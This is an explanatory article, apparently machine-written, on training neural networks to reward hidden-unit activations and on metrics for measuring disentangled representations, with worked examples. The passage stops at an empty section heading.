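# Maximising Hidden Activations and the Criteria for Disentangled Representations

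## What it means to reward hidden activations

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the numbers they produce are hidden activations. In ordinary training, engineers score only the output, and the hidden activations take whatever values improve that score. Some methods add a second score that improves as chosen hidden activations grow. The aim is sometimes faster or better learning and sometimes interpretability, which *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines as the ability to provide explanations "in understandable terms to a human". For interpretability, the idea is that a part of the network trained to respond strongly might come to respond to something specific that a person could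 name.

Such names are scarce. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

### A layer in numbers

A layer consists of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. For a whole layer with input $x$, weights $W$ and biases $b$,

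$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Each entry of $h$ is one unit's activation, and the whole vector $h$ is the layer's representation of $x$.

Take a camera with only two pixels, and an image whose left pixel has brightness 2 and whose right pixel has brightness 1. A layer of three units might treat it like this:

| Unit | Weight on left pixel | Weight on right pixel | Bias | Sum | Activation |
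|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The representation is (1, 0, 2). Unit A measures how much brighter the left pixel is than the right, B measures the reverse, and C measures total brightness above 1.

A feature is a property of the input that a representation encodes. The word has been used loosely, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies it to any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. "Left brighter than right" is a feature that unit A encodes by itself. The representation also encodes the brightness of the left pixel, but no single unit does. Recovering it requires combining units. When C is active, A − B + C equals twice the left brightness minus 1. Here that gives 1 − 0 + 2 = 3, so the left brightness is 2. The multipliers (1, −1, 1) define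 a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each unit. A feature encoded by one unit is the special case in which the direction runs along an axis.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode features as directions in general. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) adopts it as a working assumption and treats a layer's activation vector as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

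$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$$

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that, on this picture, a rotation can make units respond to a mixture of features while the features stay perfectly separate. Suppose a layer without ReLU has two units and two features, and each feature has a unit to itself. If both feature directions are rotated by the same angle, to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the first feature at strength 5 produces activations (3, 4), and the second at strength 5 produces (−4, 3). Both units now respond to both features. Multiplying the two activations by 0.6 and 0.8 and adding the results still gives 5 when only the first feature is present and 0 when only the second is.

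So it matters a good deal whether one inspects units or directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the convenient case, an image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Real networks fall short of this, partly because they encode more features than they have units, which is called superposition. Still, units are not arbitrary axes, at least in vision networks. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do.

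### An extra term in the objective

Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network does its main task. An auxiliary objective is an extra term that engineers train alongside it:

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{extra}}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra loss relative to the main loss. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a change that raises the main loss by one point still lowers the total if it lowers the extra loss by more than ten points. Both terms usually depend on the same hidden layers, so the extra term also shapes the representation that the main task uses.

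Training lowers the loss, so a reward for high activations enters this sum with a minus sign. If $A$ is the total activation of the chosen units, then $L_{\text{extra}} = -A$. In the camera example $A$ is 3, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the reward lowers the loss by 0.3.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, has the same construction with the signs reversed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained agents to maximise the expected main reward plus $\lambda$ times the sum of several invented rewards. The agents learned behaviours for the invented rewards only to improve the shared representation, and never used those behaviours.

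### Three ways to raise an activation

A unit's activation, $a(\theta, x)$, depends on the network's weights, $\theta$, and the input, $x$. Changing the weights or finding a different input can increase it. An agent can also increase it through its actions, which partly determine the next input.

Looking for a better input goes by the name of activation maximisation, or feature visualisation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit Erhan, Bengio and others with the formulation, and liken it to the 1950s experiments in which Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat and found a brain cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. In an artificial network the experimenter can compute the preferred picture instead of stumbling on it. The weights stay frozen, the search starts from a random image, and each step moves the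 image a little way in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

$$x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon \, \frac{\partial a(\theta, x)}{\partial x}.$$

For unit A in the camera example, the gradient is (1, −1). A step with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ changes the image from (2, 1) to (2.5, 0.5) and raises the activation from 1 to 2. Unit B's sum is negative, and the ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so the gradient is zero and the search cannot move from this starting image.

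On real image classifiers, an unconstrained search mostly finds noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" but no person would recognise as anything. Olah and colleagues trace part of the noise to operations that shrink the image as it passes through the network, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The usual remedy is to maximise $a(x) - R(x)$, where $R$ penalises unnatural images, for instance those with large differences between neighbouring pixels. A stronger remedy is to search only among images that a separately trained generator can produce. The results are much more realistic, but it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

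Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the trade-off explicit. They replace the single best image with a whole distribution of images,

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $s$ is the activation. At $\beta = 0$ this gives ordinary pictures, and raising $\beta$ favours pictures that activate the target more. Of all distributions that reach a given average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, on a standard measure of distance between distributions. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, drop the step-by-step search for each image and edit a compressed code for the picture directly. Their method works both for artificial units and for regions of the human visual cortex.

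Higher activation does not reliably produce a clearer picture. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a model that predicts human brain responses and searched for images that maximise the predicted response of a region that responds to faces. Their optimised image produced a predicted response of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the one photograph of a face they tried. They ran the search five times, and the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like.

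In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) fed visualisations of a classifier's output units back into the network and compared the activations, layer by layer, with those produced by natural photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the resemblance was roughly as weak as between photographs of unrelated classes. They also prove that, for an unrestricted neural network, knowing which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest values guarantees no better prediction of its other values than always guessing the midpoint. Unit C illustrates this if each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1. C gives its maximum of 1 when both pixels are fully lit and 0 when both are dark, and so does a unit that outputs the larger of the two brightnesses. When only the left pixel is lit, however, C gives 0 and the other unit gives 1. The maximising image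 alone doesn't distinguish C, which is close to an "and", from the other unit, which is close to an "or". This is a worst-case result, and many trained units may be more predictable. Still, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, cite an experiment in which strongly activating natural images could help people predict a unit's responses more than synthetic ones did.

Activation maximisation does not change the network or its data, so it cannot make the representation better or worse, though it can mislead an observer.

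We can also reward an agent for actions that raise a hidden activation. A robot that carries the two-pixel camera and is rewarded for the activation of unit C will learn to drive towards lamps. C's weights may not have changed, but the robot now collects mostly bright images, and any further training on those images will change the weights too. Jaderberg and colleagues call rewards of this kind feature control.

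The remaining option is to train the weights directly so that chosen units activate more strongly on given data. Zhang and colleagues would class this as an active method, which changes the network or its training, rather than a passive method, which examines a trained network. It could in principle produce cleaner units, but the training objective is very easy to satisfy without learning anything.

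### Why a bare reward on the weights teaches nothing

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant: $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any $c > 0$. Doubling every weight and bias in the camera's layer therefore changes the representation from (1, 0, 2) to (2, 0, 4) and raises the total activation from 3 to 6. Unit B is still inactive, C is still twice A, and any two images that shared a representation before still share one.

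One might expect the main task to stop this, since the next layer now receives numbers that are twice too large. It doesn't. Suppose the next layer computes 3A + B − C, which gives 1 for the original activations. Halve those multipliers to 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the doubled activations also give 1. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves the general rule: multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$, divide its outgoing weights by $c$, and the network computes exactly the same function. The main loss therefore stays put while the activation reward grows $c$-fold, and the total becomes

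$$L_{\text{main}} - \lambda c A.$$

As long as $A$ is positive, this falls without limit as $c$ grows. A smaller $\lambda$ slows the runaway but does not prevent it.

The growth can also do harm. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) stress in *Path-conditioned training* that two ReLU networks with the same function but different scalings can train very differently, and that extreme imbalances between layers can badly hurt learning and performance on new data.

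*Neural Mechanics* (2020) finds the same exact symmetry in linear units and in leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. Logistic units avoid the runaway growth because their output levels off at 1. But rewarding activation alone then pushes all of them towards 1 on every input, which is no more informative.

Other simple changes raise the reward too. For example, adding 10 to each bias in the camera's layer changes the representation to (11, 9, 12) and makes every unit fire for almost any image. Following the gradient makes each unit's weights drift towards the average of the inputs that already activate it, because the derivative of an active unit's output with respect to its weights is the input. Units that fire on the same images therefore drift towards the same weights, and a unit that never fires gets no gradient.

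Methods that reward activations on the weights therefore add some restraint:

- Normalisation removes the profit from scale, as when batch normalisation divides each unit's sum by its spread over a batch of examples and so cancels any common factor in the weights and bias.
- Orthogonality keeps the units' weight vectors perpendicular, so that two units cannot collect the reward for the same pattern.
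- Contrast rewards activation on some inputs and penalises it on others, as the Forward-Forward algorithm does with a layer's "goodness", the sum or mean of its squared activations.
- Competition rewards a unit for its share of the layer's activity, often the softmax share $e^{a_i} / \sum_j e^{a_j}$, so that all units cannot gain at once.

Contrast and competition block different loopholes. Contrast gives no reward to a unit that fires equally for everything, but if a unit already responds more to the rewarded inputs, doubling its weights doubles the difference. Competition also rewards larger activations somewhat. Doubling the camera's activations raises C's softmax share from 0.67 to 0.87, though no share can exceed 1. Either method may also need normalisation or a cap on the reward.

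Competition between units is also useful in visualisation. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that maximises a classifier's "hartebeest" unit will probably activate the "impala" unit as well, and that maximising the hartebeest unit's share of the softmax instead brings out features specific to the hartebeest. The drawback, as Olah and colleagues observed, is that the easiest way to raise a unit's share is often to suppress the alternatives.

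Even with all these loopholes closed, a strongly active unit may still respond to more than one thing. The value of an activation reward therefore depends on three questions. The first is what counts as a disentangled representation, one whose separate parts encode separate factors of variation, the underlying quantities that generate the data. In the camera example, the factors are the two brightnesses. Judged unit by unit, the layer is not disentangled, since A, B and C each mix both brightnesses, but a reader who may combine units can recover each brightness whenever C is active. The second question is why trained networks, including very capable ones, are so often hard to interpret. The third is whether activation rewards make representations more disentangled or easier to interpret, or only make the activations larger.

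## Measuring disentanglement when the true factors are known

Scoring a representation for disentanglement generally requires knowing the factors of variation behind the data, so researchers usually generate the data themselves. In *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of small shapes from seven factors: five textures, seven colours, three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations, and 32 positions along each axis. Each picture comes with its seven true values, so a metric can compare them with the activations and summarise the result as a number, usually between 0 and 1. Real microscope images don't come with these values. Dapueto and colleagues wanted a disentangled representation of plankton and cells, but they had to measure its disentanglement on the generated shapes. Measures such as MonoScore, which don't need a list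 of factors, are meant for cases like this.

### Three properties

Researchers have no agreed definition of disentanglement. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, reviewed about a dozen metrics and found that they measure one or more of three properties:

- Modularity: each unit encodes at most one factor.
- Compactness: each factor occupies few units, ideally one.
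- Explicitness: the factors can be recovered from the whole representation, usually with a simple model.

The first two names come from Ridgeway and Mozer (2018). Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, call the same three properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). DCI disentanglement measures only modularity, so a representation can score 1 on it and still spread each factor over many units or lose some factors altogether.

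In the two-pixel camera example, each pixel is now either dark (0) or lit (1). The factors are the left brightness, L, and the right brightness, R. The table lists five codes, which are rules that turn L and R into activations.

| Code | Activations | Modular? | Compact? | What a linear model can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | L, R | Yes | Yes | L and R |
| Copied | L, L, R | Yes | No | L and R |
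| Packed | L + 2R, 0 | No | Yes | R only |
| Dropped | L, 0 | Yes | Yes, for L | L only |
| Rotated | (L + R)/√2, (R − L)/√2 | No | No | L and R |

The packed code's active unit outputs 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value determines both pixels. But the left pixel is lit at 1 and 3 and dark at 0 and 2, so no single threshold separates the two cases. A lookup table would still recover L, so whether the packed code counts as explicit depends on how powerful a decoder one allows.

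Modularity and compactness are harder to distinguish when a representation has few units relative to the number of factors. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that if a representation has exactly as many units as factors and encodes every factor, perfect modularity implies perfect compactness. The reverse does not hold, because a compact code can encode two factors in one unit and leave another unit unused.

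They also argue that modularity matters more in practice. An orientation stored as a single number jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, while its sine and cosine change smoothly, so two units can represent it better than one. Other factors combine simpler ones. A speaker's voice includes pitch, speech rate and much else that even phoneticians can't list in full, so nobody would expect it to fit into one unit. Modularity also matters more for someone who wants to name units, because every unit has a name in a copied code but not in a packed one.

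High explicitness is weak evidence for the other two properties. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues, 2025) compared image and speech models and found that those with similar task performance could differ substantially in disentanglement.

### The DCI scores, step by step

For each factor, the experimenter trains a model to predict that factor from all the units, then measures how much each unit contributed to the prediction. Eastwood and Williams used either a lasso, which is a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The results form a matrix in which $R_{ij}$ is the importance of unit $i$ for predicting factor $j$. With a lasso, the importance is the size of the weight.

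Suppose there are $m$ units and $d$ factors. To get DCI disentanglement, divide each unit's importances by their total, so that they sum to 1:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}.$$

Then use entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a quantity is spread, to see whether the unit's importance falls on one factor or on many:

$$D_i = 1 - \frac{H(p_i)}{\log d}, \qquad H(p_i) = -\sum_j p_{ij} \log p_{ij}.$$

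A unit that matters for a single factor gets 1, and a unit that matters equally for all of them gets 0. Finally, average over the units, and weight each unit by its share of the total importance so that idle units hardly count:

$$D = \sum_i w_i D_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\sum_j R_{ij}}{\sum_{k,j} R_{kj}}.$$

Completeness is computed the same way, but from the columns. Dividing each factor's importances by the column total gives its distribution over units, $q_j$, and the completeness score is $C_j = 1 - H(q_j)/\log m$. Informativeness is computed from the prediction error. Carbonneau and colleagues scale every factor to between 0 and 1 and use 1 − 6 × (mean squared error), because the squared difference between two unrelated random numbers in that range averages 1/6.

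Now take two units and two factors with importances

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows already sum to 1. In base 2, the entropy of the first row is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469, and $\log_2 2 = 1$, so the unit scores 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. The second unit scores the same, so DCI disentanglement is about 0.53. Entropy rises steeply as soon as a second factor appears, so the score is low even for a 90:10 split, which most people would call nearly clean.

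For the rotated code, let the brightnesses vary continuously again. Turning the code (L, R) by 45 degrees gives

$$z_1 = \frac{L + R}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{R - L}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

An image with brightnesses 2 and 1 now produces activations of about 2.12 and −0.71. As with the rotated features earlier, a linear readout still recovers both factors:

$$L = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad R = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

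All four weights in this readout have the same size, 0.71, so each unit is equally important for both factors. Each unit's entropy is 1, and both disentanglement and completeness are 0. Informativeness is 1. If importances are the sizes of linear weights, a turn of just over 6 degrees produces the 90:10 split and a score of 0.53, and a turn of 15 degrees lowers the score to 0.26.

Carbonneau and colleagues think 0 is the wrong score, because the rotated code keeps the two factors as independent as before and a metric should allow for the rotation. But each unit now mixes the two factors, so someone inspecting the units one at a time could not name either unit after a single factor. Activation rewards usually act on single units, so the score of 0 is the relevant one when the aim is to make those units readable.

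A unit split evenly between two factors scores 0 if the data have two factors but 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 if they have eight, so scores from different datasets are not directly comparable. Scores also depend on the prediction model. Carbonneau and colleagues found that a lasso gave pure noise more than 0.3 for both modularity and compactness, because even a useless regression has a few weights larger than the rest. The lasso also rated copied codes as perfectly compact, because it kept only one copy and discarded the others. A random forest gave a compactness of about 0.7 when each factor had two copies among eight units and 0.4 when each had four, close to the 0.67 and 0.33 that the formula implies. Carbonneau and colleagues judged DCI with a random forest the best all-round choice, though it was the slowest metric they ran.

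### Scores based on mutual information

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a factor $v$ and an activation $z$, both sorted into bins,

$$I(v, z) = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b) \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

The mutual information gap, or MIG, ranks the units by their information about a factor and subtracts the runner-up from the winner. It then divides by the factor's entropy, the most that any unit could know about it:

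$$\mathrm{MIG}_j = \frac{I(v_j, z_{\text{best}}) - I(v_j, z_{\text{second}})}{H(v_j)}.$$

The overall score is the average over factors. In the camera with dark and lit pixels, each factor carries one bit. Under the rotated code, unit 1 determines the left pixel, L, when both pixels match and gives no information about it when they differ. Each case occurs half the time, so unit 1 carries half a bit about L. Unit 2 also carries half a bit about L, so the gap is 0.

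The gap measures compactness. The packed code scores a perfect 1, since one unit holds everything about L and the other holds nothing. A factor copied across units scores 0, and Carbonneau and colleagues found that this is true whether there are two copies or four, because the formula leaves out every unit after the second.

Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score works from the unit's side. For each unit, find the factor about which it carries the most information, and compare the rest with it:

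$$M_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j \neq \text{best}} I(v_j, z_i)^2}{(d-1)\, I(v_{\text{best}}, z_i)^2}.$$

Squaring makes the modularity score far more lenient than DCI. Suppose the 0.9 and 0.1 in the worked example were bits of information about one-bit factors. The modularity score would be 1 − 0.01/0.81 = 0.99 and MIG 0.80, while the DCI formula applied to the same numbers gives 0.53. The rotated code still scores 0 on all three. Carbonneau and colleagues found the modularity score too high in most of their experiments, including for pure noise.

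Both information scores also depend on how finely one bins the data. With one bin, nothing can be learned, and with very many bins and few samples, a real relationship can disappear. Tools now tend to report several scores together. *Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) lists DCI and MIG alongside a third score, SAP, which also takes the gap between the two best units but uses prediction accuracy instead of information.

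### Holding a factor fixed

Another family of metrics is based on the idea that if two images share a factor's value, the unit for that factor should give the same output for both. The two best-known scores are named after BetaVAE and FactorVAE. Both are variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short representation and rebuild the input from it, with a penalty that keeps the representation simple.

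To compute the BetaVAE score, the experimenter picks a factor and draws many pairs of images that share its value. The experimenter then takes the absolute difference between the two representations in each pair, unit by unit, and averages these differences over the pairs. A linear classifier predicts from the averages which factor was fixed, and the score is the classifier's accuracy.

The FactorVAE score uses many batches of images, each with one factor fixed at one value. For each batch, the experimenter divides each unit's activations by their usual spread and finds the unit that varies least. Each unit is then matched to the factor that was most often fixed when that unit varied least. The score is the share of batches in which the least-varying unit's matched factor is the one that was fixed.

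Using only the least-varying unit closes a loophole. With several factors, every factor in a mixed code may leave its own pattern of small and large differences, and the BetaVAE classifier can learn the patterns. Carbonneau and colleagues built a code with eight factors in which each unit was an even blend of two, and the BetaVAE score was still perfect. (In the two-unit rotated example the trick fails, because both units change by equal amounts whichever brightness stays fixed.)

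*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) scored a series of constructed codes on the main metrics. The table shows three of these codes. The redundant code is modular by the paper's definition.

| Score | Rotated code | Redundant code | Random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| FactorVAE | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| MIG | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
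| DCI completeness | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| DCI informativeness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The rotated code has a nearly perfect BetaVAE score, but its FactorVAE score is no better than that of noise. The redundant code also scores like noise on FactorVAE, although it scores high on every other metric. Neither score falls to 0 for a random code, because guessing among three factors is right a third of the time.

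Some criteria use interventions. In ordinary data, a unit may follow colour only because colour is correlated with shape. One can test this by changing the colour, holding everything else fixed, and observing the unit. The Interventional Robustness Score of Suter and colleagues (2019) measures how little units are affected by changes in factors they are not supposed to encode. As Carbonneau and colleagues describe it, the experimenter fixes the target factor, records the average activation of its units, changes the other factors, and measures how far the average moves. After many repetitions, the experimenter keeps only the largest shift, and the final score averages these largest shifts over the values of the target factor. A unit that is usually unaffected by colour but changes sharply for one rare shade will score badly, which is appropriate if someone plans to rely on it.

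In their tests, the score did not work as designed. Codes that blended factors scored high, and even a perfect code could not get the maximum score, because two images in the same bin still differ a little. Interventions also need either a simulator or an enormous dataset, because holding seven factors fixed, with ten values each, may require examples of any of ten million combinations.

One can also intervene on the representation and observe the output. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) measures how much the output changes when the experimenter moves one unit through a fixed range, and whether different parts of the network respond to different factors. Policy selectivity is a similar measure for agents. The agent acts to change one feature, and the score is that feature's share of all the change in the representation.

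### Disentanglement as symmetry

Higgins, Amos and colleagues proposed a definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that begins with transformations instead of factors. Examples are moving an object sideways, moving it up, or changing its colour. If one can undo every transformation, and carry out any two in a row to get another, the transformations form what mathematicians call a group. The definition supposes that the group splits into independent subgroups,

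$$G = G_1 \times G_2 \times \dots \times G_n,$$

for instance one for sideways moves, one for vertical moves and one for colour changes.

Let $f(w)$ be the representation of a state of the world $w$. The representation is disentangled, with respect to this split, if it meets two conditions. Every transformation $g$ needs a counterpart that acts on representations, so that

$$f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w).$$

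Moving the object and then encoding the scene must give the same result as encoding the scene and then applying the counterpart of the move. The space of representations must also split into matching parts, $Z = Z_1 \oplus \dots \oplus Z_n$, so that the transformations in $G_i$ change only the part in $Z_i$. A stricter version also requires every counterpart to be linear, meaning multiplication by a matrix.

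Nothing here requires a part to be a single unit. Take an object's orientation $\theta$, stored as a cosine and a sine. Turning the object by an angle $\varphi$ multiplies this pair by a rotation matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta \\ \sin\theta \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos(\theta + \varphi) \\ \sin(\theta + \varphi) \end{pmatrix}.$$

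A single unit could not do this. A quarter turn would have to multiply its activation by some number $c$, and since four quarter turns bring the object back to the start, $c^4 = 1$. The only real solutions are 1 and −1, and either way a half turn would leave the activation unchanged. So the strict version requires at least two units for orientation, which violates the one-unit-per-factor criterion.

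The parts don't have to line up with the units either. In the rotated camera code, raising the left brightness moves the representation along the direction (1, −1), and raising the right brightness moves it along (1, 1). If the brightnesses can rise and fall freely, those two directions are a valid split, so the code counts as disentangled under this definition even though its DCI disentanglement is 0.

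The definition and the metrics can also differ on orientation in three dimensions. Turning a book forwards and then sideways leaves it in a different position from turning it sideways and then forwards. Rotations about different axes therefore don't split into independent subgroups, so under the definition one part of the representation should hold the whole orientation. A metric that lists three angles as three factors would require a separation that the symmetries rule out.

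The definition requires someone to choose the transformations and the split, and a representation may be disentangled under one choice but not another. Factors such as object category have no obvious transformations. The definition also gives only a yes or no answer, so it can't measure how close a representation comes to being disentangled. Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics*, set a looser standard for representations of language. They ask for one subspace per factor, such as sentiment or tense, plus a subspace for the remainder, and they tolerate a little leakage between them. Neither standard guarantees that any single unit will be interpretable.

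### How far the metrics agree

The metrics disagree more than we would expect from their measuring different properties. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), who proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about the model or the data, also compared six metrics. Five of them correlated on dSprites, a simple set of drawn shapes, but only mildly on more realistic images.

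Carbonneau and colleagues tested whether this would affect which model a team chooses. They trained 36 BetaVAE models on each of two image datasets, Cars3D and SmallNORB, using six penalty strengths and six representation sizes. They then ranked the models by each metric and compared the rankings. The correlations were often weak and sometimes negative, so two teams using different metrics would have chosen different models, even in some cases where both metrics were designed to measure the same property.

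Individual findings can depend on which score is used. BetaVAE's penalty has a weight, β, which its designers set above 1 to encourage disentanglement. In *L-VAE*, Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025) found that values below 1 gave better disentanglement on one dataset. They plotted this comparison using the BetaVAE score, on which evenly blended units got full marks. The finding may well be right, but a modularity score would be stronger evidence.

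Theoretical studies give reasons for the disagreement. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) concludes that the usual metrics fail two basic requirements, which are to give high scores to all representations that are disentangled by definition and low scores to all that are entangled. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* describes two ways an entangled model can score well, first in toy examples and then in trained models. It also tests whether its replacement metrics predict how well models handle new combinations of familiar features. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) compared the popular metrics on modularity, compactness and explicitness, and proposed a new one, EDI.

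The metrics can also rank models identically. *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored six models that infer actions from video, for use in training robots, and modularity, MIG and DCI put all six in the same order. The paper's own model came first with 0.86, 0.68 and 0.88, and the runner-up had 0.58, 0.37 and 0.60. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because the paper scored its own model's four groups of units separately but treated each rival's representation as a single block, which cannot keep factors apart.

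Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough recent comparison in *Who Guards the Guardians?* They built codes by formula, as in the camera table, instead of training encoders, so any strange score had to come from the metric. They set out four requirements. A score should not depend on how correlated the factors are. It should fall when a code loses an independent factor, but not a redundant one. It should stay the same when units are added without adding information, and it should be about 0 for a random code. None of the metrics they tabulated met all four.

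$R^2$, the share of each factor's variation that a trained readout can explain, came closest. But a linear readout can explain all of that variation from the rotated code. $R^2$ is the most dependable of these metrics, but it measures explicitness and doesn't show whether anyone could interpret a single unit.

Joshi and colleagues prove that if a code drops some independent factors and encodes the rest perfectly, its DCI disentanglement score still approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. No unit is important for a dropped factor, so that factor doesn't contribute to the weighted average. In one of their experiments with 1,000 samples, the score did fall as they removed factors, but it is safer to read it together with informativeness, which reflects the loss.

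### What correlated factors do to the scores

Most of these metrics suit factors that vary independently, which real factors rarely do. Carbonneau and colleagues note, for example, that the colour of fruit in photographs depends on its type. Such dependence is also a problem for some definitions of disentanglement. One strict definition, which Plachouras and colleagues describe as applicable mostly to toy datasets, requires every unit to be statistically independent of the rest. If colour depends on type, units that accurately encode the two will also be statistically dependent, so the correct representation will not meet this definition.

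The metrics err in both directions. Joshi and colleagues took a perfect code, with one unit per factor, and changed only the correlation between the factors. MIG started at about 0.8, short of 1 even in the ideal case, and fell to about 0.2 when the correlation reached 0.99. When L and R nearly always match, the unit for R carries almost as much information about L as the unit for L does, which narrows the gap that MIG measures.

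The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, goes wrong the other way. It pairs each factor with a different unit, chooses the pairing with the highest correlations, and averages them. Suppose two units each output their own factor plus a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the other. If the factors have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, each unit's correlation with its own factor is

$$r(\rho) = \frac{1 + \varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

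With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, MCC rises from 0.89 for independent factors to a nearly perfect 0.99 at a correlation of 0.9, although the units are equally mixed in both cases. This matters because MCC is popular in neighbouring fields. Joshi and colleagues found 62 conference and journal papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering causal or independent factors. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, nine on $R^2$ and two on DCI.

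DCI disentanglement depends less on correlation, but it fell to nearly 0 for almost any linear mixing among ten factors, so a slightly mixed code scored almost the same as a useless one. It can also give a perfect code a score below 1 when one factor fully determines another. If the second factor is the cube of the first, a flexible prediction model can use either unit to predict either factor, and it divides the importance between the two units. With a linear model, the score may stay at 1.

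In trained models the effect can look small. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports results for its own method on drawn scenes with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors. DCI fell from 0.84 without correlation to about 0.80 in each case, and the FactorVAE score went from 0.98 to 0.93, 1.00 and 0.97 respectively. These changes were about as large as the variation between three training runs. The model was also retrained for each dataset, so a change in the score could reflect the representation, the metric or both.

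Redundant factors raise the question of which factors should count as the true ones. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electric circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines the resistance, and current and resistance together determine the voltage, so only two quantities can vary freely. A representation of temperature and current alone therefore keeps all the information, and a network could equally well encode voltage instead of current. In their tests, $R^2$ and DCI could detect that a factor was redundant when it depended on one other factor, as resistance does here, but no metric could when it depended on two others jointly, as voltage does.

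Wide representations add a further difficulty, and interpretability researchers often study layers or sparse autoencoders with thousands of entries. For linearly mixed codes, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten units per factor, although the wider codes were just as mixed. MCC has a problem with small samples. Among many units, some will correlate with any given factor by luck, and the best match among $m$ random units and $n$ samples grows roughly as

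$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \log m}{n}}.$$

In practice the inflation was larger than this estimate. With half as many units as samples, and as many factors as units, pure noise scored 0.83 on MCC. A language model layer with 4,096 units and a few hundred labelled examples has an even higher ratio of units to samples. Joshi and colleagues advise computing every metric on a random representation of the same size and reporting that score next to the real representation's score.

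## Measuring interpretability when no factors are known

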